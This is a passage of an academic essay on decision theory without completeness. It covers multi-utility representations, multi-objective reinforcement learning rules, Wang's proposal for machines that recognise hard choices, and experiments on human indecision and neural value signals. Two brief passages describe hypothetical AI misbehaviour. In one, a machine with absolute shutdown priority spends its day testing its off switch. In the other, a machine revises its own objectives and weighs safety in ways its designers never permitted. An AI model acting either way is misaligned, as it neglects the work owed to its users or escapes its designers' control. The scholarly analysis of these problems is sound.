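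This conflict can't arise for someone with complete preferences. If she ranks M at least as high as L, she prefers M+ to L, and if she ranks L higher, she prefers L+ to M. A defender of completeness can therefore count the puzzle as evidence against gaps. *Hard Choices Made Harder* goes further and argues that no decision theory for people with incomplete preferences can satisfy a few conditions that are each plausible on their own.

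Francis and Gustafsson defend the improved gamble, pointing out that we can't always defer to what we would think if we knew how the coin had landed. Suppose one gamble gives L+ on heads and L on tails, and another gives L on heads and L+ on tails. She knows she will prefer one of them once she sees the coin, but she should be indifferent now. They also argue that we should look at the reasons behind her preferences. Fulfilment favours the plain gamble on heads and the improved gamble equally strongly on tails, so it cancels out. Pay favours the plain gamble on one side of the coin and the improved gamble more strongly on the other.

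They have another argument against judging gambles one state at a time. Suppose a person should prefer one gamble to another whenever she prefers its outcome in some states and doesn't prefer the other gamble's outcome in any state. Consider three gambles whose outcomes depend on which of three equally likely states occurs.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | L+ | M | L |
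| Y | L | L+ | M |
| Z | M | L | L+ |

X beats Y in state 1, and she has no preference between their outcomes in the other two states. In the same way, Y beats Z in state 2, and Z beats X in state 3. A rule that *requires* her to prefer X to Y therefore makes her preferences circular, which is a serious problem for the rule. But a defender of the plain gamble only has to say that she *may* choose it, and that weaker claim doesn't create the circle.

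Either answer is a problem for a theory that allows gaps. If she may choose the plain gamble, she may turn down a raise in both careers merely because of how the outcomes line up with the coin. If the plain gamble alone were changed to give L on heads and M on tails, she would have to take the improved gamble, because it would pay more within the same profession whichever way the coin landed.

If she must take the improved gamble, she would presumably pay a small fee to exchange the plain gamble for it. But once the coin has landed, she may swap L+ for M on heads, or M+ for L on tails. She would then have what the plain gamble would have given her, less the fee. A rule like Petersen's prevents this loss by making her judge the whole plan before she pays. After the toss, she then has to refuse a swap that would have been acceptable if she hadn't paid the fee.

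Taking the improved gamble also means that her preferences between gambles can't depend only on her overall preferences between their outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson give another example. One job pays \$160,000 with 35 days of holiday, and the other offers an even chance of \$100,000 with 55 days or \$200,000 with 5 days, which averages \$150,000 and 30 days. Suppose the person values pay and holiday each in proportion to its amount, but can say only that a day of holiday is worth between \$1,000 and \$4,000 to her. At \$1,000 a day, the job with 5 days is better than the certain job, and at \$4,000 the one with 55 days is better, so she doesn't definitely prefer the certain job to either of them. Yet the certain job beats the gamble at every value in her range, because it offers more money and more holiday than the gamble does on average. She can see this only by keeping track of pay and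 holiday separately.

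## Choosing with several numbers instead of one

The person who could value a day of holiday only within a range was in effect using a set of utility functions, one for each value in the range, and checking whether the same option scored highest on all of them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected a theory without completeness to look something like this. Aumann wanted such a theory because he thought that, although all the axioms of expected utility describe people badly, only completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*).

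### Aumann's single function

Aumann showed in 1962 that one function can still do part of the job. He kept transitivity and independence, dropped completeness, and weakened continuity. His version says that if adding any chance of A to B, however small, gives a gamble better than C, then C is not better than B. With finitely many outcomes, there is then a utility function $u$ such that

$$\text{if she prefers A to B, then } E[u(A)] > E[u(B)],$$

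where $E$ stands for expected value, and the two sides are equal if she is indifferent. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem we can also reason backwards, from the numbers to the preferences. In Aumann's we can't.

Suppose the career chooser again gives astronomer a utility of 1 and debt collector 0. She is indifferent between L and a gamble with a 55% chance of astronomer and a 45% chance of debt collector. For L+, the chance of astronomer that makes her indifferent is 56%. She prefers M to the gamble if that chance is 40% or less, and the gamble to M if it is 70% or more. Between those figures she neither has a preference nor is indifferent. Aumann's theorem then allows any utility for M strictly between 0.4 and 0.7. A utility of 0.6 ranks M above both legal careers, and 0.5 ranks it below both. A utility of 0.55 puts M level with L, although she doesn't find them equally good. Someone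 who saw only the utilities couldn't tell which comparisons she had made and which came only from the number chosen for M.

The function is still useful for choosing. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, points out that the option with the highest expected utility is always maximal, meaning no available option is better. But the function doesn't identify the other maximal options. With M at 0.6, M scores highest of the three careers, but the scores don't show that L+ would have been just as reasonable.

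Another theorem in Aumann's article was false as he first stated it. In a 1964 correction, he showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if we assume a stronger form of continuity. *Another Corrigendum to Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2019) is a further correction.

### Requiring every function to agree

To represent the gaps as well, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions. In their theorem,

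$$\text{she weakly prefers A to B if and only if } E[u(A)] \ge E[u(B)] \text{ for every } u \text{ in } \mathcal{U}.$$

The theorem assumes transitivity, independence and a stronger form of continuity. This form of continuity means that if she weakly prefers each gamble in one sequence to the corresponding gamble in another, and both sequences converge, she weakly prefers the first limit to the second. Dubra and colleagues asked whether a weaker condition would be enough. It is enough for finitely many outcomes, but McCarthy and colleagues proved that the weakest condition Dubra and colleagues had in mind is not enough for infinitely many.

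Two functions describe the career chooser.

| | M | L | L+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Second function | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Both functions put L+ above L, so she prefers L+. The first puts M below both legal careers and the second puts it above both, so M is unranked against each of them. We can add M+, the better-paid musical career, with scores of 0.41 and 0.71. She then prefers M+ to M, but neither musical career is ranked against either legal one. Luce's threshold and Gert's ranges of numbers could not represent this pattern.

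The set also settles Hare's coin puzzle. Both functions rank the improved gamble higher because it offers better pay in each profession, so she must prefer it. Anyone who thinks she may reasonably choose the plain gamble must therefore reject this kind of representation, probably by giving up the independence assumption.

Maximising only one function from the set can lead to an option she likes less. For example, the first function gives M and a 40% chance of becoming an astronomer the same utility, 0.4, but the second gives M a higher utility, 0.7. She therefore prefers M, but someone who used only the first function might choose the gamble. An average that gives some weight to both functions avoids this mistake, and any such average is a function of Aumann's kind.

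Evren compares someone who has preferences of this kind to a coalition that follows the Pareto criterion, with each utility function as a member. Some preferences need infinitely many functions, even when there are only a few possible outcomes. Working out everything the person might choose is then like finding every Pareto-optimal arrangement for an infinite population.

### Hausner's ordered lists

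In "Multidimensional Utilities" (1954), Melvin Hausner also replaced the single number with a list, but he did so because he dropped continuity while keeping completeness. Lists of expected utilities, compared like words in a dictionary, can then represent a person's ranking of gambles.

Someone who would accept no extra risk of death for any amount of money has preferences like this. Her list might give her chance of survival first and her expected wealth second. Offered (1, \$0) or (0.999999, \$1 million), she takes the first. If we ranked one option above another only when it was at least as good on both numbers, these two would be unranked. So to tell whether a person has gaps in her preferences, we need to know how she compares the lists as well as what is in them. Hausner's method ranks any two options, so it can't represent the person in Raz's example. If she put artistic fulfilment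 first, she would prefer M.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that safe machines need both departures from the standard theory. They want a machine to allow for people who can't compare two options, and to use an ordered list of numbers to give an instruction to shut down absolute priority over its other tasks. But if the first number is the chance that the machine obeys the instruction, then the smallest increase in that chance outweighs any amount of useful work, so the machine might spend the whole day testing its off switch instead of working.

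### Three ways to deliver water

Engineers often want a machine to pursue several objectives at once. Suppose a program controls a lorry that brings water to two villages, and its objectives are the tonnes delivered to each. The program can follow one of three policies, or rules for what to do in every situation. It can take 10 tonnes to the northern village, take 10 to the southern one, or make the longer trip to both and deliver 4 tonnes to each. The policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

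One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto set consists of the policies that no other policy dominates, which here means all three.

The commonest way to choose among them is a weighted sum. If the northern village has weight $w$ and the southern village $1-w$, the three policies get

$$10w, \qquad 10(1-w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4.$$

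The larger of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no weights select the third policy. If it had delivered 6 tonnes to each village, any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it. If we plot the policies on a graph and join them with straight lines, maximizing a weighted sum can select only policies on the outer edge of the resulting shape. The third policy, at (4, 4), is not on that edge because it lies between the origin and the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10).

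Whether this is a fault depends on whether the program may choose at random. Tossing a coin between the two villages gives each an average of 5 tonnes, which dominates (4, 4). Qiu, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if the program may randomise and we judge policies by their averages. If it may not randomise, weighted sums can miss some of these policies.

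The average outcome matters if the lorry goes out every day and the water keeps, because both villages then get about 5 tonnes a day. But if there is only one delivery, in an emergency, one village gets nothing. *gTLO* (2022) distinguishes between scoring the average outcome and averaging the scores of the outcomes. Suppose the score is the amount that the worse-supplied village receives. The coin toss has an average outcome of (5, 5), which scores 5, but each of its possible outcomes scores 0, so its average score is 0. Dividing the water gets a score of 4 by either method, so it loses to the coin toss by the first and beats it by the second.

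### Rules that select the divided delivery

Several non-linear rules select (4, 4) from the three policies. The table shows some of them, with both objectives weighted equally.

| Rule | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted sum | 5 | 5 | 4 | either of the first two |
| Highest worst objective | 0 | 0 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Highest product | 0 | 0 | 16 | (4, 4) |
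| Smallest largest shortfall | 10 | 10 | 6 | (4, 4) |

The last rule is a version of Chebyshev scalarisation. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable score on each objective, which is 10 here, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. Qiu and colleagues show that varying the weights lets it reach every Pareto-optimal policy, with or without randomising. If its solution isn't unique, it can also return a policy that another policy matches on one objective and beats on the other. A threshold rule also works here. If the program must give the northern village at least 3 tonnes and then give the southern village as much as possible, it divides the water.

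These rules are harder to use in training. A learning program usually calculates an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the value of what follows. Suppose the lorry goes north one day and south the next. The total is (10, 10), so its worst objective is 10. But each day's worst objective is 0, so a program that scores the days separately and adds the scores gets 0. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which a program with a threshold rule settles on a policy that another available policy dominates.

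Experiments also show that programs do not always learn what the rules allow in theory. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a program that used weighted sums missed parts of the Pareto set even with eleven settings of the weights. Chebyshev scalarisation also lost some solutions it had found earlier in training. A method that directly learned the Pareto set found most of the solutions. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed Chebyshev rule handled policies like (4, 4) better than weighted sums did, but still had trouble when the Pareto set also had breaks. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports practical failures with smoothed worst-objective and product rules, although both could in principle reach such policies.

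Every rule in this group except the threshold rule ultimately gives each policy a single number. These rules weigh the objectives more flexibly than a weighted sum does, but they still rank any two policies or treat them as tied.

### Wang's identification problem

Wang argues that stopping at the Pareto set and leaving its members unranked doesn't help a program recognise a hard choice. Two options can both be in the set even though one is obviously better. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If cake is one of the objectives, neither option dominates the other. The set can also include options that someone finds equally good. One shopper may be indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges, while another finds the two bundles incommensurate. Neither bundle dominates, so the Pareto set is the same for both shoppers.

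Engineers could reply that a Pareto set is only meant to remove bad options before someone decides. Wang accepts this but objects that no later step in the usual methods draws the missing distinction. A weighted sum, for example, would rank all the remaining options.

Wang proposes using several reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. The proposal is based on a theory by Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurate if it is permissible to rank either above the other. If all the models favour one option, the machine prefers it. If they all score two options equally, it is indifferent. If they disagree, the choice is hard. This approach applies the method of Dubra and colleagues to a machine.

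We can test it on the earlier job offers, where the person values a weekly hour of free time at between \$500 and \$3,000 of yearly pay.

| Job | Pay | Free hours a week | Total at \$500 an hour | Total at \$3,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | \$90,000 | 20 | \$100,000 | \$150,000 |
| School | \$70,000 | 36 | \$88,000 | \$178,000 |
| Orchestra | \$50,000 | 40 | \$70,000 | \$170,000 |

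All three jobs are in the Pareto set. But the school scores higher than the orchestra at both ends of the range, and therefore everywhere in between, so the set of utilities removes the orchestra. It leaves the law firm and the school unranked, and a raise of \$100 at either wouldn't change that. The set of utilities therefore separates clear preferences from gaps in the ranking, which the Pareto set could not do.

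The machine handles equality less well. If two jobs have the same total at \$500 an hour and also at \$3,000 an hour, they must have the same pay and the same hours. With two objectives and more than one set of weights, the machine can therefore be indifferent only between options with identical scores on both objectives. It can't represent someone who finds some jobs incommensurate but thinks two very different jobs are exactly equal. Parfit thought such equality impossible, so he would not have counted this as a flaw, but Chang thinks it can occur.

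The result also depends on where the range of permissible weights ends, which somebody has to decide. The law firm and the school are tied at \$1,250 an hour. If the engineer sets the upper limit at \$1,200, the law firm is clearly better, but if she sets it at \$1,300, the choice is hard.

We also can't tell from the numbers why the models disagree. Suppose another person believes that an hour has one correct value for her, somewhere between \$500 and \$3,000, but doesn't know what it is. Her set of functions is identical to the first person's. Wang acknowledges the difference between these cases and contrasts the proposal with robust optimisation, which is used when the correct weights exist but are unknown. But the machine's calculations are the same in both cases, so an engineer has to supply the interpretation. A set of utilities therefore avoids the objection to Pareto sets only if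 we already know that it describes permissible weightings and not guesses.

Wang claims that no current AI agent can identify hard choices, but the argument is strongest for programs that explicitly optimise, such as those that plan a car's path. Wang concedes that it may not apply directly to large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Wang answers that these models aren't really weighing the options, and that existing studies of their choices assume complete preferences or fail to distinguish gaps from ties. This shows only that nobody has demonstrated the ability in language models, not that they lack it.

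### Chang's complaint about parity

Chang would not be satisfied even if the machine found every gap correctly. In a 2024 essay that Wang quotes, she accepts that some advanced designs allow for uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy, but says hard choices are "a distinct phenomenon" and need a new approach. A gap alone doesn't show whether L and M are on a par or incomparable.

A modeller can answer that the set contains more information than the gap it produces, because each of the two functions ranks L and M, but in opposite orders. If both rankings are permissible, L and M are on a par in Rabinowicz's sense. To represent incomparability as well, the modeller could allow gaps in the individual rankings, and count L and M as incomparable if every ranking in the set leaves them unranked.

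This answer draws the distinction Chang wants, but it needs more than a set of ordinary utility functions, since each of those ranks every pair. It also lacks the kind of difference in value she describes, which has a size but favours neither side. The first function puts M 0.15 below L and the second puts it 0.15 above, so each difference favours one of the careers and only the set as a whole is neutral. Someone who thinks parity consists of permissible disagreement will find this adequate. Chang doesn't define parity that way, so she can say that the model reproduces the right pattern but leaves out the relation that explains it.

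### How the agent finally acts

An agent with two utility functions still has to choose one option. The simplest solution is to choose by a weighted average of the two, which always yields a maximal option. In the career example, the average ranks M above L+ only if the second function gets more than about 53% of the weight. The choice of career then depends on a weight that the person's preferences don't determine.

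Evren describes a two-stage alternative that economists have used to explain a variety of behaviour. The agent first finds the maximal options, then uses a second criterion to choose among them. The criterion could be a coin toss, but an agent that randomly picks one of its functions for each choice might swap L+ for M and then M for L, unless it also follows something like Thornley's policy of remembering what it has turned down.

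Once a machine has recognised a hard choice, Wang writes, it could also hand the decision to a person, which Chang favours. This works when decisions are rare and slow. Wang describes a study of the American liver transplant system in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating organs, plotted their effects on deaths, regional fairness and transport, and left the choice among the undominated rules to policymakers. But a self-driving car can't return control to its driver whenever safety and comfort conflict.

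The machine could also pick at random, which is fast, uses few resources and is perhaps fair. Wang thinks this is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but often inappropriate for more important decisions. Picking at random may also make it harder to hold the machine accountable, if machines can be accountable at all, because the choice no longer follows from the machine's internal states.

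The remaining possibility is for the machine to revise its objectives until it prefers one option, as a person might commit herself to music. Wang argues that no known technology lets a machine do this as freely as people do, because even programs that modify their own rewards follow a procedure that people designed. It is also unclear whether anyone should want this, since a machine that may change how much weight it gives to safety could make hard choices in ways its designers would never have permitted. Limits on the changes would help, but Wang doubts that limited autonomy would be easy to separate from full autonomy.

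## What experiments show about human choosers and the brain

A set of utility functions can describe someone who neither ranks two options nor finds them equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw how often this happens as a factual question, but few economists tried to answer it before the 2000s. Experimenters usually find out what people prefer by making them choose, and someone who has to choose will pick something even without a preference.

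### Paying to put off a choice

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone a decision. According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), each person could commit to a gamble, commit to a sum of cash, or accept slightly smaller prizes to keep both options open and decide a week later.

This experiment applies the small improvement argument. If a participant found the gamble and the cash equally good, the bonus would make committing to either one better than waiting. Someone who passes up both bonuses is therefore not indifferent. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

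But someone with complete preferences might also wait, for example because she will know by next week whether she needs cash for a car repair. *Are preferences incomplete?*, a forerunner of the study, accepts that choices cannot directly reveal that someone is unable to compare two options. It instead infers this from a wish for flexibility, which can have other causes.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran experiments with 282 people at the University of St Andrews, who chose from 26 menus of two to five headsets. In these experiments, 128 people had to pick a headset every time, while the other 154 could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, one person in four won a headset from a randomly selected menu. Winners who had put off choosing from that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, so an indifferent person had no reason to delay. Winners who changed an earlier choice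 paid more.

About a third of the participants who could defer their choice did so at least once. One of them chose headset V over W and Y, and Z over the same two, but deferred when offered V and Z. An incomplete ranking that places V and Z above W and Y, but does not rank V against Z, explains all three answers.

Of the people who had to choose every time, 57% never violated the weak axiom of revealed preference, compared with 71% of those who could defer. The difference came mainly from people who scored as indecisive on a personality questionnaire. Of these, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. For decisive people, the figures were 70% and 72%.

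These results suggest that some inconsistent choices come from people who had no preference and had to pick anyway. But people who skip menus have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus, the difference of 14 percentage points shrank to about 4. A further experiment, with gambles instead of headsets, found no significant overall difference. In the first headset experiment, 58 people paid to defer even when the menu contained a single headset, so they can't have been struggling to compare it with another one. The main analysis leaves these people out, though the result holds with them included.

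*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* proposes a payment scheme that gives indifferent people a better way to answer. A person who selects every item on a menu gets one at random and keeps all her money, but she loses some of the money if she selects only some items and later switches to another.

### Saying "I don't know"

A more direct method is to ask people. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had 639 people compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid \$11 if the word was a verb and \$9 if it wasn't. People could say that they preferred one gamble, ranked the two exactly the same, or didn't know how they ranked them.

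To give people a reason to answer carefully, Nielsen and Rigotti had an algorithm use each person's answers to choose between two further gambles for them. The algorithm ignored any question the person had answered with "I don't know". Of the 639 people, 39% gave that answer at least once, but it made up only about 3% of all answers. The most anyone gave it was 17 times out of 50.

Several checks suggest that people distinguished not knowing from indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% said the two ranked the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They tended to report indifference between similar gambles and indecision between very different ones. Nielsen and Rigotti also ran a test in which they hid some of the payments. When both gambles contained the same hidden payment and were otherwise identical, people still said the gambles ranked the same. When the hidden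 payments differed, 36% said they didn't know.

Most people who didn't know how they ranked two gambles seem to have been undecided about how much risk to accept, rather than unsure how often the word of the day is a verb. Among people who were certain of that probability, 36% reported indecision, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain. When the experimenters told a new group the exact probability, 37% reported indecision.

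The same 639 people also had to choose between the gambles without the extra answers. When they had stated a preference, they chose the same way again 86% of the time. But 95% of the people reversed at least one stated preference, and Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign of further gaps that people didn't report. This evidence is weak, because each person stated about 45 preferences. Someone with just a 5% chance of reversing each one by mistake would have a $1 - 0.95^{45}$, or about 90%, chance of at least one reversal. Nielsen and Rigotti's better argument is that reversals were most common on the questions where other people said they didn't know, but people may just make more mistakes on hard questions.

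People also reverse their preferences when the experimenter asks in a different way. In 1988 Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described two road safety programmes to participants. The first cost \$55 million and was expected to leave a country with 500 casualties a year, while the second cost \$12 million and was expected to leave it with 570. When people chose directly, 67% preferred the first. Other people saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the first.

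*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) treats such results as evidence that people often lack a clear preference. If they had a settled rate of exchange between money and casualties, both methods should have revealed it. Or they may have had one, but choosing directly made them focus too much on casualties, or filling in a figure made them focus too little on them. An analyst who used only one method would have found a rate of exchange and seen no sign that the two methods disagree.

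### Leaving the choice to chance

People often give a different answer when an experimenter repeats a question. If the repetitions are far apart, they may have forgotten what they said or changed their minds. In 2017 Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva therefore repeated questions about gambles several times in a row, and told participants about the repetition. A large majority still varied their answers, mostly when the gambles were hard to compare. Many were also willing to pay a small fee to let a coin decide.

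Neither someone who is indifferent nor someone who can't decide has a reason to pay for a coin toss. Agranov and Ortoleva suggested that people may like to randomise. Such a liking is compatible with complete preferences, because a person could prefer a coin toss between two gambles to either gamble alone.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to separate a liking for randomising from indecision. Subjects could bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn without knowing how many balls of each colour it held, or enter a lottery with a known chance of winning. That chance rose step by step over a series of choices. Each time, they could take the bet, take the lottery, or let a random device pick.

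An indifferent person should use the device at most once, because if the bet is exactly as good to her as a 45% chance of winning, she should prefer a 50% chance to the bet. But about half of the subjects used it more than once. In a second experiment, about half of these people were never willing to pay for the device, which fits indecision. About a third were always willing to pay, which fits a liking for randomising.

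Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, found a way to identify some answers that even a liking for randomising can't explain. They showed 218 University of Toronto students pairs of shapes and let them bet on which had the larger area, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. The students could bet on either shape or mix the two bets in any proportion. They also compared each bet with lotteries with known chances of winning, and could give a range of lotteries for which they were happy to receive either the bet or the lottery with equal probability.

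Suppose a student gives the range from 45% to 55% for both bets. At the top of the range, she accepts an even chance of the left bet or a 55% lottery when she could have had the 55% lottery outright. She does the same for the right bet. If her preferences are complete, both of these mixtures are at least as good to her as the lottery. If she also likes mixing, then combining the two mixtures must be at least as good as the worse of them, and so at least as good as the lottery. But exactly one of the bets will win, so the combination wins with a probability of

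$$0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.525.$$

She would have to find a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance. If her preferences have gaps, there is no contradiction, because her answers show only that she didn't find the 55% lottery better than the mixtures.

The students mixed the two bets in 63% of rounds. Their answers fitted indifference in 32% of those rounds and a liking for mixing in another 38%. Neither explained the remaining 30%. Halevy and colleagues treat that share as a minimum estimate of indecision, because a person whose ranking has gaps may also give answers that a complete ranking would allow. They argue that confusion wasn't the cause, because students who had done well in a quiz about the rules gave similar answers.

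They also compared a pair of squares with a pair of rectangles of almost the same areas. The students picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But they valued both bets at exactly 50% in half of the rounds with squares and in only 18% of the rounds with rectangles, where they more often gave ranges. A student can compare two squares by side length alone, but has to combine height and width to compare two rectangles. Indecision therefore seems to depend on how many attributes people must combine, as well as on how hard it is to find the right answer.

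### Circles and budgets

A utility function also requires transitivity. Amos Tversky reported the best-known violation in 1969, using five gambles. The first gave a 7/24 chance of winning \$5, and each later one raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last gave an 11/24 chance of \$4. Tversky showed each chance as the shaded part of a disc. People could hardly see the difference between neighbouring discs, so they tended to pick the larger prize. When they compared the first gamble with the last, the difference in chances was obvious, and they tended to pick the better chance.

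Tversky selected eight Harvard students who seemed prone to circular preferences and had them choose from each pair of gambles 20 times. If we count the gamble a student chose more often from each pair as the one she preferred, most of the students had preferences that formed a circle.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged this way of counting in 2011. Suppose a person ranks three options in the order A-B-C on a third of days, B-C-A on another third and C-A-B on the rest. Her ranking is transitive every day, yet she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and B over C and C over A just as often.

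A stricter test is to add up these three probabilities. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a circle, so the sum can't exceed 2, however her rankings vary. In this example it is exactly 2. If she made each choice 90% of the time, the sum would be 2.7, and her preferences would have to be intransitive on at least some days. Regenwetter and colleagues applied tests of this kind to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the supposed violations were consistent with transitive preferences.

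This defends transitivity but not a single utility function, since a person whose ranking changes needs more than one. It doesn't support completeness either. If the person in Raz's example always takes L+ over L, and tosses a coin whenever M is one of the two options, she passes the same test. Her choices look the same as those of someone who ranks M above both legal careers on half of all days and below both on the other half.

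Researchers have also tested consistency by having people divide a budget at many different prices and scoring their choices with Afriat's efficiency index. In one of the largest such studies, published in 2014, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets each to divide between two assets, only one of which would pay out. The average score was 0.88, which can be read as wasting about 12% of the budget. People with higher scores also tended to be wealthier, even after the researchers allowed for income and education.

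Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (*Ever since Ellsberg*, 2026) applied stricter tests to the choices of 154 people who divided budgets among three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three possible situations. People knew that one situation had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two. Only 20 people, or 13%, were perfectly consistent with some utility function, but most were close, and at least 68% had consistency scores above 0.9.

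Expected utility did much worse. None of the 154 participants fitted it perfectly, and only 29% scored above 0.9. A person can depart from expected utility and still be consistent. For example, she may always buy most of the asset with the known probability, even when one of the others is cheaper. Expected utility can explain this at one set of prices only if she thinks the first unknown situation has a probability below a third, and at another set only if she thinks the same of the second. She can't believe both, because the two probabilities have to add up to two thirds. A single ranking of all the ways to divide the budget can still explain her choices.

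So one ordinal number per option approximates many people's choices well in these experiments, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's more informative number often doesn't. But the options in these experiments are amounts of money, which are about as easy to compare as options can be. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how someone would choose between careers.

### Refusing to trade

Some people say they would not exchange certain things for money at all. Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied such refusals in 2000 by asking people to judge a fictional hospital administrator. In one version, he had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. People were outraged that he would even consider such a trade-off. They condemned him more if he thought for a long time, even when he then saved the boy. In another version,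 he could save only one of two children, and people thought better of him if he took a long time to decide.

Tetlock called the first choice a taboo trade-off and the second a tragic one. Neither refusal nor outrage shows that the options are incommensurate, since someone who would save the boy at any price has ranked them. Assigning a number to each outcome leaves out the judgement that the administrator shouldn't have weighed the options, unless we count his deliberation as part of the outcome.

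These refusals cost people nothing, so people may refuse partly to show others that they have principles. Gregory Berns and colleagues tested this in 2012 by offering real money. People in a brain scanner first chose between opposing statements about themselves, some trivial and some about matters such as killing an innocent person. They could then earn up to \$100 for each statement they had chosen by signing a document that said the opposite. They sold some statements but refused to sell others. When they considered the ones they refused to sell, the scanner showed more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to recalling rules.

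In other cases, many people accept even a small payment. In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered students in Germany a choice between €10 and saving a laboratory mouse that would otherwise be killed. About 46% took the money. When students bargained over the mouse in a market, more than 70% were willing to let it die for €10 or less.

The two experiments are hard to compare, since some of the students probably never thought a mouse's life was beyond price. Refusing \$100 also doesn't show that someone would refuse \$1 million, and researchers can't easily test that. So some people genuinely refuse modest sums, but they may be giving the mouse's life absolute priority or just have a very high price.

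### Looking for a common currency in the brain

If the brain computes a single number for each option, some cells might respond equally to different things that an animal wants equally. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for such cells in two monkeys. The monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices while the researchers recorded the activity of 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes.

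The choices gave an exchange rate for each pair of juices. Suppose a monkey chose one drop of grape juice about as often as three drops of apple juice. Some cells fired at about the same rate whether it chose one drop of grape or three of apple, and faster if it chose two drops of grape or six of apple. Other cells responded to the value of just one of the juices on offer, or to which juice the monkey chose. In 2020 Padoa-Schioppa's group showed that weak electrical stimulation of this area could change which juice monkeys chose, so the activity seems to affect choices and not merely accompany them.

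The evidence in people comes mostly from brain scans. In 2012 Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed studies that used food, money and other goods. They concluded that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the lower forehead, increases with how much a person values any of these goods. They described this activity as a common currency for choice.

A scanner measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many cells, so separate groups of cells for food and money could look like one group. In 2013, Daniel McNamee, Antonio Rangel and John O'Doherty trained a program to predict a good's value from finer patterns of brain activity. In one area, a program trained on one type of good also worked for others. In a neighbouring area, the patterns for food and small consumer goods differed. The brain may therefore keep separate values for different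 types of good as well as a shared one.

Even the shared value is represented on a scale that changes with the offers. Padoa-Schioppa reported in 2009 that cells in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex adapt to the range of amounts available. If a monkey can get up to ten drops instead of three, the same cell's firing rate rises less with each extra drop. Like the scores for pay and free time in the job example, the rate can guide a choice within one set of offers, but we can't compare it across sets without correcting for the change of scale.

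Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not normally use a common currency. An experimenter who finds a cell that fires more for better juice can't conclude that the cell represents value, because better juice also changes what the monkey pays attention to and how eagerly it prepares to drink. They also pointed out that a simpler mechanism could produce the same choices, because an animal could learn directly what to do in each situation. If pressing the left lever leads to juice, the tendency to press it grows stronger, and the animal never needs to compute how good the juice is.

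The two theories make different predictions about new choices. Suppose a monkey has chosen between grape and apple juice, and between apple juice and peppermint tea, but never between grape juice and the tea. If it values drinks in a common currency, the two known rates of exchange imply the third and so predict its first choices between grape juice and tea. If it has only learned what to do in familiar situations, it may have to learn this choice from scratch. In a 2008 experiment, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered monkeys three drinks in pairs. They found that the rates of exchange for two pairs implied the third, and that most cells responded to a drink's value in the same way whatever the alternative was. This favours a common currency for drinks, at least in monkeys with long practice, but it is poor evidence about how people compare a career in law with one in music.

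### One dopamine signal or several

Dopamine gives another reason to think the brain uses a single number. Midbrain cells that release it fire in a burst when a monkey unexpectedly receives juice. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the cells respond to the light instead. If the juice then fails to arrive, their firing drops. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that this pattern resembles the reward prediction error used to train machines, which is the reward received plus the reward now expected, minus the reward expected before.

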